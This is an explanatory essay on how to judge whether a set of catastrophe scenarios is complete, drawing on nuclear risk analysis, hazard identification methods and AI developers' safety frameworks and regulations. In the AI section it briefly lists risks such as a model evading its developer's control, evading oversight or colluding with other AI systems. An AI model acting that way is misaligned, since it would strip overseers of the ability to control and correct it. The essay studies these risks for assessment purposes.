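# How to judge whether a set of catastrophe scenarios is complete enough

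## What it means for a scenario set to be complete

Analysts assess risk to find out what harm an activity could cause and how likely that harm is, usually so that somebody can decide whether the activity should go ahead. Most assessments are based on scenarios, which are chains of events that lead from a starting event to a specified harm. For example, a pipe breaks, the backup pump fails to start, and the reactor core overheats. Analysts draw up a list of scenarios, called the scenario set. In a probabilistic assessment, they estimate how likely each scenario is and add up the results. In a deterministic stress test, they leave likelihood aside, pick a few severe scenarios and check whether the system withstands each one. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have relied on such lists for decades, and AI developers have started to write their own.

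A catastrophe left off the list of scenarios adds nothing to the calculated risk, just as if it could not happen. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a keynote address given after more than sixty years in the field, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. To judge whether that criticism holds in a given case, we need to know what a complete list would be.

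### The risk triplet

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a 1981 paper by the risk consultants Kaplan and Garrick, which begins by separating hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of danger. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a large liner. One hazard can start many scenarios, so a team may list every hazard and still miss most of the ways those hazards do damage.

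Risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it happens? Each answer fills one place in a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

The following table does this for an imaginary chemical plant. The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom row upwards, which gives the chance of at least as much damage as each row lists. Plotting this column against damage gives the "risk curve".

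| Scenario (s) | Probability per year (p) | Deaths (x) | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic leak | 100 in 10,000 | 1 | 121 in 10,000 |
| Fire | 20 in 10,000 | 10 | 21 in 10,000 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and wanted decision makers to see the curve instead. In the table, multiplying probability by consequence gives 0.01 deaths a year for both the leak and the explosion, although hardly anyone would regard them as the same problem.

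Each row in a scenario list is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst counts some events twice. The number of rows is a poor measure of completeness, since an analyst can lengthen the list by splitting "fire" into ten kinds of fire without covering any new events.

If risk is defined as the set of triplets, then two teams that search the same plant by different methods and produce different lists have found two different risks. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) addresses this problem by treating any team's list as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios, which depends on the problem and not on the search method. A list is then complete if it matches the true set within the stated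 scope, but nobody knows the true set, so no list can be checked against it.

### The "other" category

Kaplan and Garrick knew this objection from critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US government study of accident risks at commercial nuclear plants. They paraphrased it roughly as saying that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so every analysis is incomplete, however careful. No analysis can satisfy these critics, because they worry about the scenarios nobody thought of.

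Some have accepted that a list of accident scenarios may be incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They argued that the alternatives to reactors also need a risk analysis, which would have the same limitation, so the limitation cannot favour one option over another. This reply seems too quick because it depends on the omissions being about equally serious for each option. There is little reason to expect that when one option is new and the other has a long operating record.

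Kaplan and Garrick proposed making the list logically complete by adding row N + 1, "other", which contains by definition every scenario that the first N rows do not. They admitted that this looks like a trick but argued that it is useful, because it replaces an open-ended worry with the question of what probability to assign to the last row. They also saw that analysts always have one piece of evidence about that probability. No scenario in the "other" row has happened yet, since otherwise somebody would have given it a row of its own. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to turn this into an estimate.

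Suppose plants of some type have run for a total of 1,000 plant-years without an unlisted accident, and the analyst began by treating every frequency of such accidents as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem then gives a 5% chance that the true frequency is above about 3 in 1,000 per year (a shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of plant-years). That is thirty times the frequency of the explosion in the table. A more optimistic starting assumption would produce a lower figure, but the difference would come from the assumption rather than the operating record.

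The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kaplan and Garrick noted that the count of "other" events is zero at every plant, because analysts move any surprise onto the list once it has occurred. The count would therefore be zero even for an industry that had had five surprises. Readers would learn much more from the number of times analysts had to add a row after an event. The last row also needs a figure for damage, but Kaplan and Garrick discussed only its probability. It is hard to see what single damage figure could represent everything from a nuisance to a disaster.

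A row for unlisted scenarios marks the gap in the set but doesn't measure it. The row does give reviewers a place to ask for a number, and leaving it out is in effect the same as entering zero.

### Missing factors and missing combinations

A scenario can be missing because nobody thought of one of the factors that drive it, or because analysts knew every factor but never examined that particular combination. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) drew this distinction in a review that covered fourteen safety assessments of radioactive waste burial sites. Completeness is especially important in this field because its analyses may have to cover up to a million years into the future. The factors, known as features, events and processes, include the climate, groundwater flow and the condition of the metal canisters.

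With enough work, analysts could in principle cover every combination of factors. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that ten factors with five possible outcomes each yield almost ten million scenarios, while policy and corporate studies that rely on experts typically develop between four and eight. A fast enough computer could work through all of them. If that isn't feasible, analysts can at least report what share they covered and how they chose it.

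More computing cannot find a factor that is missing from the model. Tosoni and colleagues listed some reasons experts leave factors out: they search in the areas they know best, misjudge a factor's importance, or drop an idea to fit in with the group. Repeating the exercise with people from other disciplines helps somewhat, although workshops tend to favour consensus over diversity. The reviewers doubted that better methods would help much and thought the field must rely on accumulated experience. A simulation of ten million futures may therefore cover every combination of its factors but still leave out many relevant ones, and readers cannot tell this from its size.

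Some gaps in a scenario set are deliberate rather than failures of imagination. Garrick complained that analysts know how to produce more complete assessments of nuclear plants but choose not to, often because regulations do not require it. The additions he wanted included recovery after an accident, interactions between reactors on the same site, and sabotage. Such omissions are the easiest to repair. They also show why a claim of completeness is meaningless until its author states which system, harms, and period it covers. For example, a set could include every route to reactor core damage but leave out land contamination.

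### Complete and sufficient

A decision maker rarely needs every scenario. A set is sufficient if the missing scenarios would not change the decision. The term for this in the nuclear-waste literature is "comprehensiveness." Garrick, too, asked in 2018 for a complete set of the *important* scenarios, which is much less than Kaplan and Garrick's critic demanded.

Tosoni and colleagues call a list of factors complete if it includes every factor relevant to the repository, and comprehensive if it includes every factor that influences the repository significantly. They found no accepted standard for combinations of factors, but suggested that a set should contain every scenario in which some part of the system misses its performance target, because the rest do no harm. In their example, a copper canister is under pressure from the surrounding rock. Analysts simulate the heaviest load first, 60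 megapascals, and work downwards until they reach 40 megapascals, where the canister holds. They can skip the lighter loads without losing anything that bears on safety, because a lighter load never does more damage than a heavier one. The shortcut depends on this relation between load and damage, which the reviewers conceded may not hold in real repositories.

They also warned of a problem with leaving out scenarios because they are improbable. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into a hundred variants of 1 in a million each. Under a rule that ignores anything below 1 in 100,000, the original scenario stays on the list but all hundred variants drop off, even though together they are the same scenario.

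A year later the group proposed a more general test in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019). It uses residual uncertainty, the uncertainty about the risk estimate that remains after the analysis. They express this as lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system breaches a safety limit. If the highest acceptable probability lies outside the bounds, the scenario set is comprehensive, because the analysis has shown the system to be either safe or unsafe. If it lies between them, the set is not yet comprehensive.

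For example, suppose the regulator accepts a breach probability of up to 1 in 1,000, which is 10 in 10,000.

| Bounds from the analysis | Verdict | Extra probability from unlisted routes that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 in 10,000 | Safe | Anything above 4 in 10,000 |
| 2 to 30 in 10,000 | Undecided | There is no verdict to overturn |
| 20 to 90 in 10,000 | Unsafe | None |

Bounds of 2 to 6 support a decision that more work on the same factors would not change, but bounds of 2 to 30 do not support one. The bottom row has by far the widest bounds and still supports a decision, because the decision depends on where the bounds lie relative to the limit. Narrowing the bounds is useful when the limit falls between them.

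*Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2019) gives the full account of a trial of the method on a near-surface repository in Belgium. The site is Dessel, according to Aalto University's *Defence of doctoral thesis in the field of systems and operations research*. *Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2020) gives the inputs. The model has nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and the decay of the concrete, each with two or three possible states, which makes 1,152 combinations. The researchers also set out fourteen scenarios by hand to reproduce an earlier study of the same repository.

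They joined the nine factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which, with probabilities attached. Where sources of judgement disagreed, they kept the range of possible probabilities. For example, the chance of high water flow was 13.6% under one assumption and 36.9% under another, so they allowed every weighted average of the two. Computer simulations gave a range for the chance that a given combination of factors leads to too high a radiation dose. They then used an optimisation routine to search for the lowest and highest overall breach probabilities compatible with all these ranges.

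The first bounds ran from 0.03% to 99%, which rules out almost nothing. They later narrowed to 3.30% to 86%, apparently because of an adaptive method of choosing which simulations to run. Whether the narrower bounds help depends on the limit. If the limit is 10%, neither result settles whether the site is safe. If it is 1 in 1,000, the first result is still undecided, but the second would mean the site is unsafe, because even its lower bound is above the limit. These results don't apply to the real site, since Tosoni and colleagues assumed most of the probabilities to illustrate the method and state that the case is not an actual safety assessment. The example does show how far apart the bounds can be with just nine factors.

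The bounds cover doubts about the nine factors and their combinations. They don't widen to account for a tenth factor that nobody listed, because that factor isn't in the network. Let *b* be the upper bound, *L* the limit and *m* the probability of a breach by some unlisted route. The analysis reports "safe" when *b* is below *L*, but the system is certain to be within the limit only when *b* + *m* is below *L*, and the analysis contains no information about *m*. This is the same gap as the empty "other" row, though the criterion shows how large the entry would have to be to matter. In the first row of the table above, the "safe" verdict can still hold if unlisted routes have a total probability of up to 4 in 10,000. Whether they exceed that figure is much easier to debate than whether the list is complete.

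### What an omission does to the result

Leaving a harmful scenario out of a probabilistic assessment makes the estimate of total risk too low. The size of the error depends on the measure used. If the explosion is left out of the imaginary chemical plant's scenarios, the expected toll falls from 0.04 to 0.03 deaths a year, which might be mistaken for a rounding difference, but the estimated chance of a hundred deaths falls to zero on the risk curve. An average can therefore look stable between versions of a list even when the newer version omits the catastrophe the assessment was meant to find.

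Salo and colleagues made this their main objection to studies that draw conclusions about overall risk from only a handful of scenarios. Safety regulators often want conservative estimates, which may be above the true risk but should not be below it, because wrongly accepting a dangerous system is usually far worse than wrongly improving a safe one. An estimate that ignores the scenarios nobody built can be too low. If the forgotten factor is a safeguard, however, the estimate comes out too high. And if analysts force the listed probabilities to add up to 100%, they spread the missing share over the remaining scenarios, which hides the gap and can push the total either way.

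Adding a missing harmful scenario can change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse, so omissions cannot overturn the result in the bottom row of the limits table. Someone with limited time to check a scenario set should therefore spend it on the assessments that came out well.

A deterministic stress test gives a pass or a fail for each scenario, with no total that an omission could distort. Passing every scenario does not show what would happen in a case that nobody ran. Tosoni and colleagues observed that under this approach comprehensiveness can only mean that the scenarios are representative, and that the results do not show whether analysts should add more. Supporters of such tests can fairly answer that analysts should choose scenarios severe enough to cover the milder ones. *Scenario development for safety assessment in deep geologic disposal* (2024), a review of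 repository practice, lists this "bounding" of uncertainty among the field's common approaches, alongside probabilistic ones. Bounding works in the canister example because a canister that holds at 40 megapascals will also hold at 20, even if nobody ran that case. The same pass is no evidence about corrosion, which damages the canister by a different mechanism and needs its own scenario.

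## The scenario sets now used in AI risk assessment

An auditor who asks an AI developer for its scenario set is likely to get a list of categories. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name the catastrophes a company watches for and the precautions it will take as its models improve. A typical entry, "chemical and biological weapons", is closer to a hazard than to a scenario, because it leaves out who wants the weapon, which steps the model helps with and how people are harmed.

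According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' policies, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained no list of scenarios. All three companies describe some form of threat modelling, in which staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm, so fuller sets probably exist internally. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. An outside auditor can check whether a whole category is missing, but to check the scenarios within a category, they would need documents that the companies don't publish.

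### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how a developer should draw up its list. The Code is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's terms as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The part on catastrophes, in the Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

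Every signatory has to analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision makers.

Signatories must also search beyond those four, starting from five broad types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They compile candidate risks within these types, drawing on past incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and warnings from the EU's AI Office. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. An appendix adds an explicitly non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of risk, such as an ability to evade oversight or a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

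The Code requires signatories to look for missing hazards and suggests sensible methods, including literature reviews, forecasts, and interviews with experts and members of the public. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing of the model to look for unexpected behaviour. However, the Code places this testing in the analysis of risks that a signatory has already identified, so a company could confine it to those risks.

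The search ends with a filter. A candidate can count as a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Signatories must describe their search to the AI Office and justify the risks they found. The reporting measure doesn't require them to list the candidates they rejected, although an auditor looking for omissions would want to read that list first.

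For each identified risk, signatories must develop scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail. The measure includes no test for whether there are enough, although the scenarios affect how models must be evaluated. For example, evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario would. If no scenario includes a well-funded attacker, nobody has to test the model with that attacker's skill. A developer may also skip independent external evaluation of a new model that it considers about as safe as an older one if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. A scenario missing from the older model's set can therefore also be missing from the new one's.

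The Code's closest equivalent to an allowance for unlisted scenarios is the safety margin that signatories must include when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must reflect uncertainties in the assessment, and the Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example. A signatory could read this as covering omitted scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row does, but could just as easily read it as covering only errors in its tests.

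The chairs who led the drafting also worried about the regulator's ability to notice new risks. In a statement on the final text, they wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit to do this work.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to comply with it. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

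- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Unlike the EU's list, this one is closed, and it leaves out scenarios that a casual reader might assume it covers. If criminals direct a cyberattack with a model's help, the second item seems not to apply, because people are supervising. The definition excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents. It also excludes election manipulation, unless the model does one of the three things above as well.

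A framework must address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the handling of safety incidents. None of the ten covers searching for other kinds of catastrophe or testing whether the scenarios suffice. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require an annual recommendation on the definition of "catastrophic risk".

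An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly described it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. On that view, the short list is defensible, because the law requires developers to disclose what they do so that others can judge it, and developers can cover more scenarios if they choose. But disclosure is less effective against omissions than against other faults, because readers of a published framework have to think of a missing scenario themselves before they can criticise its absence.

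### What the developers cover

The table gives the categories in the three companies' frameworks in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared them.

| Framework | Main categories | Under study | Stated basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development | Cyber operations | Commissioned research, and talks with experts, forecasters and other companies |
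| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Includes long-range autonomy, and nuclear and radiological | Five criteria, applied with internal research and outside advice |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development | Misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) | "Early research" into where severe harm was most likely |

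The table shows what the companies covered that month, which may differ from what they cover now. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and replaced version 2.2 of its main policy in February 2026. An auditor would first have to establish which version of which document governs the model in question.

These lists differ. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation, which is also one of the EU's four compulsory risks. After consulting experts, Anthropic left out highly persuasive models as "not yet sufficiently understood". OpenAI was studying nuclear and radiological risks, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic counted them among their main categories. Some of these differences may reflect different products or definitions of catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so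 an accident that kills 500 people would be catastrophic under California's law but not under OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI gives the clearest rule for which risks to include. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, something that would not have happened without the AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Outsiders can check a decision against such a rule, but not against "early research". However, the rule tends to exclude the least understood risks, because a catastrophe that nobody knows how to test for isn't measurable. Anthropic's reason for omitting persuasion has the same effect.

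The companies can reasonably reply that a framework links each category to a measurable threshold and to precautions that apply once a model crosses it, so without a test nothing would trigger the precautions. Putting a poorly understood risk in a second tier, as OpenAI does with its research categories, seems a good compromise because it keeps the risk visible without implying that anyone can measure it.

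None of the three frameworks described much of a search for new categories of risk. Anthropic's specified no step before release for finding them. The company does use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. OpenAI's framework mentioned the same methods. These can turn up surprises, but they are better suited to finding new ways around a safeguard than new kinds of catastrophe. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas, but did not explain how. Meta, which came closest to a procedure, holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios, and designs new assessments if they find any.

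### How outside raters scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the criterion, 50% means that it takes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

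Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score. OpenAI scored highest on it with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, Meta with 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI with 22% each. The median was 16%, and Microsoft, Naver and Cohere shared the lowest score of 7%. A framework that combined the best passage from every company would have scored 47%.

| What the raters looked for | Result |
|---|---|
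| Coverage of the main risks in the literature | OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43%, all others lower |
| Documented reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| A commitment to search for unknown risks before release | All twelve between 0% and 10% |
| Risk models, meaning step-by-step accounts of how harm could occur | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, all others between 4% and 29% |
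| Monitoring for new risks after release (scored under risk treatment) | Meta 63%, G42 and Cohere 25%, all others 10% or less |

To earn full marks for the pre-release search, a company would need a dedicated process, both in-house and with outsiders, for finding risks nobody had specified in advance. Its framework would also have to state how much time, access and expertise the searchers get, and why that is adequate. No company came close to full marks. The raters also looked for a rule that surprising test results must lead to new scenarios, and no company scored above 10% on that.

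Stelling and colleagues point out that the first version of OpenAI's framework described its risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a dedicated workstream for adding new ones. Version 2 has no equivalent commitment.

The raters scored only what the frameworks commit to, so a low score doesn't prove that a company isn't looking for risks. Anthropic, for instance, published an account of open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because the raters couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. They also checked only whether a process was present, not how good it was. They disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of one company they rated, G42.

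A more serious limitation for an auditor of coverage is that the first criterion measures agreement with the literature. For chatbots, the checklist lists cybersecurity, CBRN, manipulation, and loss of control through autonomous AI research. A developer that covers all of these and breaks loss of control into parts also passes the criterion on exclusions, because by the raters' standard it has excluded nothing. It could earn full marks on both criteria and still miss any catastrophe that the literature has also missed. Only the low-scoring criteria on unknown risks address such catastrophes.

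### No agreed test of sufficiency

The lack of a stopping rule in the Code and in SB 53 reflects the state of the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It concludes that there are no objective criteria for what makes a scenario set "sufficient". Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attack techniques. Mapping how people might lose control of an AI system is harder still, because there are no past cases.

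In one leading proposal, by Murray and colleagues, analysts divide a risk by who attacks, what they target and how, then select representative scenarios from the combinations. For each scenario, they estimate how often someone tries, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm follows. Historical data provide a baseline, and experts judge how much an AI model would add. The result is a range for expected annual damage that leaves out damage from any scenario the analysts did not select.

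For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. Such estimates can still show which attack routes matter most or which precaution helps more. They are much less useful for setting a safety threshold, which requires knowing how bad things could be.

An incomplete estimate isn't always too low. Suppose an analyst lists five separate scenarios and gives each a probability of 1%, for a total of 5%. If the true figure is 0.2% each and unlisted scenarios add another 2%, the true total is only 3%. The workshop participants had many doubts about such inputs, which often rest on sparse data and expert judgement. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a published figure as a minimum without checking how cautious its component estimates are.

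The workshop also favoured using several risk models side by side, because agreement between models with different assumptions should raise confidence. That seems right for the probability of a given scenario. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the set of scenarios is complete if all the modellers took their scenarios from the same few sources, since their models would then all implicitly assign zero probability to the same omitted catastrophes.

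*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and sorts the difficulties by type. On risk identification, it reports that many developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to the tools it can access, how the company releases it, and the systems customers build around it. For example, a model that can write code but not run it poses different risks once someone connects it to a company's servers. The paper also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

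The reviewers classify this narrow focus as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that the field broadly agrees on what companies should do but companies have yet to do it. They treat two other problems as challenges to traditional risk management itself. The first is finding unknown risks that arise from complex interactions, since the standard hazard-identification techniques come from bounded and predictable systems. The second is identifying unprecedented events when incident databases over-represent whatever attracted publicity. An auditor could fairly mark a developer down today for a shortcoming of implementation, but it is harder to fault a company for failing to use a method that nobody has yet shown to work.

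Timing makes the task harder because developers assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. A scenario set that was adequate at release can therefore become inadequate even though the model hasn't changed. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register, the document that records identified risks, also record its scope, assumptions, identification methods and every later change. An auditor can then at least reconstruct how a category came to be missing.

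### Catalogues of published risks

One way to check a developer's list is to compare it with a much longer one. The best-known candidate is the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled from risks that other authors had already described. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a large catalogue of diverse risks, both potential and observed, many of which overlap. Stelling and colleagues cite it among the works that define the "main risks in the literature", so it already influences what counts as good coverage.

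Overlap between papers inflates the number of entries in a catalogue. If forty papers each warn about AI-assisted bioweapons in slightly different words, the catalogue can gain forty entries for one hazard. Removing the duplicates would make the count more accurate, but it would still not measure coverage, because nobody knows how many hazards there are in total.

The entries also depend on one another, because researchers read one another's work, write about risks already under discussion and build new classifications from old ones. Merging the papers can't recover a risk that the whole field has overlooked, or one that people inside a company know about but have never published. Koessler and Schuett, whom Ziosi and colleagues cite on this point, recommend such classifications as a way to reduce blind spots but warn that they may give a misleading sense of completeness when no empirical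 data support them.

Entries in a catalogue of risks also tend to be hazards or broad kinds of harm, not chains of events. A developer could have a scenario under every heading, but the only one under "cyberattack" might be a lone amateur using a chatbot to write malicious code. The category would count as covered even though the set omitted a state intelligence service running thousands of AI agents at once.

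The comparison is still worth making because it can prove that something is missing, though not that the set is complete. An auditor can merge the duplicates, set aside entries outside the agreed scope, and ask the developer to match each remaining entry to a scenario or explain why it was left out. This takes little work and would expose the unexplained exclusions that Stelling and colleagues found at most companies.

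## Rebuilding the list with structured hazard identification

Comparing a scenario set with a catalogue can only reveal risks that somebody has already published. To find others, an auditor can set the existing list aside and build a second one from a description of the system. The usual method is structured hazard identification, in which a team goes through the description part by part and asks a fixed set of questions about each part. Any credible scenario that appears only on the new list is an omission from the old one.

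Process engineers have used structured hazard identification since the late 1960s. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) write that these methods are recognized worldwide but have several persistent difficulties. The results depend on how well people can imagine failures, the work is long and repetitive, and it is hard to cover every mode of operation, including start-up and shutdown.

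### What guides each search

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the drawings of a plant. The team divides the design into sections, such as the pipe between two vessels, and states what each section is supposed to do. It then combines guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. "No flow" might lead the team to a blocked filter, and "reverse flow" to a chemical running back into the wrong vessel. For each deviation that could really happen, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. A HAZOP is good at finding departures from the design, but it is more likely to miss flaws in the design, which can cause harm while every quantity is within its intended range. It can also miss events that hit many sections at once, such as a flood, because the team looks at one section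 at a time.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each component, or each step of a procedure, could fail and what would happen next. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. Because the team considers one failure at a time, it tends to miss accidents that need two failures together and accidents in which nothing fails.

FMEA can also identify a scenario and then rank it too low to get attention. Teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide which failures to prioritise. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores are only rankings, so multiplying them has no mathematical meaning. This matters most for rare catastrophes. A failure that scores 10 for severity, 1 for probability and 10 for difficulty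 of detection gets 100, which ranks it below a failure that scores 5 on all three and gets 125. An auditor looking for catastrophes should therefore ask for the full list, not only the failures that the team prioritised.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a quicker, guided form of brainstorming. A facilitator goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if something went differently, for example if a clinic did not receive its list of patients. Facilitators can write prompts to suit the problem, so they can ask about people and organisations as easily as about equipment. Because the prompts are not fixed, the search is only as thorough as the team's experience allows, and the team can easily miss a technical failure that none of its members has come across.

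Fault trees and event trees are better for working out how a known hazard develops than for finding a new one. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and works forwards, splitting at each safeguard according to whether it works, so three safeguards give up to eight outcomes. Trees can capture the multiple failures that FMEA misses, and analysts can attach a probability to each branch. But somebody has to supply the starting point, so a harm that nobody has thought of won't get a fault tree.

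Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as problems of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back; a "controller" can be a person, a team or a piece of software. For every command, they then ask whether it could lead to harm in any of four ways:

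- nobody gives it;
- somebody gives it when it is unsafe or incorrect;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Finally, they work out how each of these "unsafe control actions" could happen. This can reveal accidents in which all the equipment works, such as when two teams each assume the other has closed a valve. STPA is weaker at finding harm that doesn't involve any command in the diagram, such as damage from slow corrosion.

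### One tank, two lists

Suppose a pump fills a tank with a flammable liquid. A sensor measures the level, and a controller sends the pump a stop command when the tank is full. An operator can switch off this automatic stop during maintenance. The table compares an FMEA of the four components (pump, sensor, controller and tank) with an STPA of the two commands (the automatic stop and the operator's override).

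| Scenario | On the FMEA list? | On the STPA list? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor sticks at "half full" and the tank overflows | Yes, as a sensor failure | Yes, as a stop command that never comes |
| The pump's seal wears out and liquid leaks | Yes, as a pump failure | No, because no command goes wrong |
| The operator leaves the automatic stop switched off, and the next shift doesn't know | No, because every component works | Yes, as an override that lasts too long |
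| The pump stops at the set level, but liquid still in the pipe overfills the tank | No, because every component works | Yes, as a stop command that comes too late |
| A supplier delivers the wrong liquid, which reacts with the contents of the tank | No | No |

Only one of the five scenarios is on both lists, although neither team has made a mistake. A more thorough team could close some of the gaps. If the STPA diagram included a manager who orders inspections, the analysts would ask what happens when nobody orders one, and would probably find the worn seal. If the FMEA team treated the operator's tasks as components, it would probably find the forgotten override. In both cases, the team would find the new scenario by asking the same questions about a fuller description of the system.

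Both lists omit the wrong delivery because the descriptions begin at the pump. A HAZOP team might still have caught it by applying the guide word "other than" to the liquid in the pipe.

Real lists are harder to compare. In *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues applied FMEA, STPA and a blended method to the start-up of a heat exchanger. They report that effective metrics for comparing the results don't readily exist, and propose a metric for how much the interactions between people, equipment and procedures contribute to an accident scenario. This could help someone choose a method for a system in which such interactions matter, but it would not show how many scenarios all three methods had missed.

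### How far teams agree

A simpler test is to give two teams the same system and count the hazards both find. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team used SWIFT and the other HFMEA, a version of FMEA for health care. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, on the same day and with the same two facilitators.

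Two of the researchers then compared the lists independently. They agreed only moderately at first, so they added a category for partial matches and discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

| | SWIFT list | HFMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 (28%) | 16 (22%) |
| Partial match | 11 (18%) | 14 (19%) |
| No match | 33 (54%) | 42 (58%) |

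The numbers of full matches differ because one entry sometimes matched two on the other list. Even with partial matches included, each team found less than half of what the other found. Agreement also varied between tasks. Four of the five risks on each list for the blood test had a full match, but none of SWIFT's five or HFMEA's thirteen risks for scheduling the appointment did.

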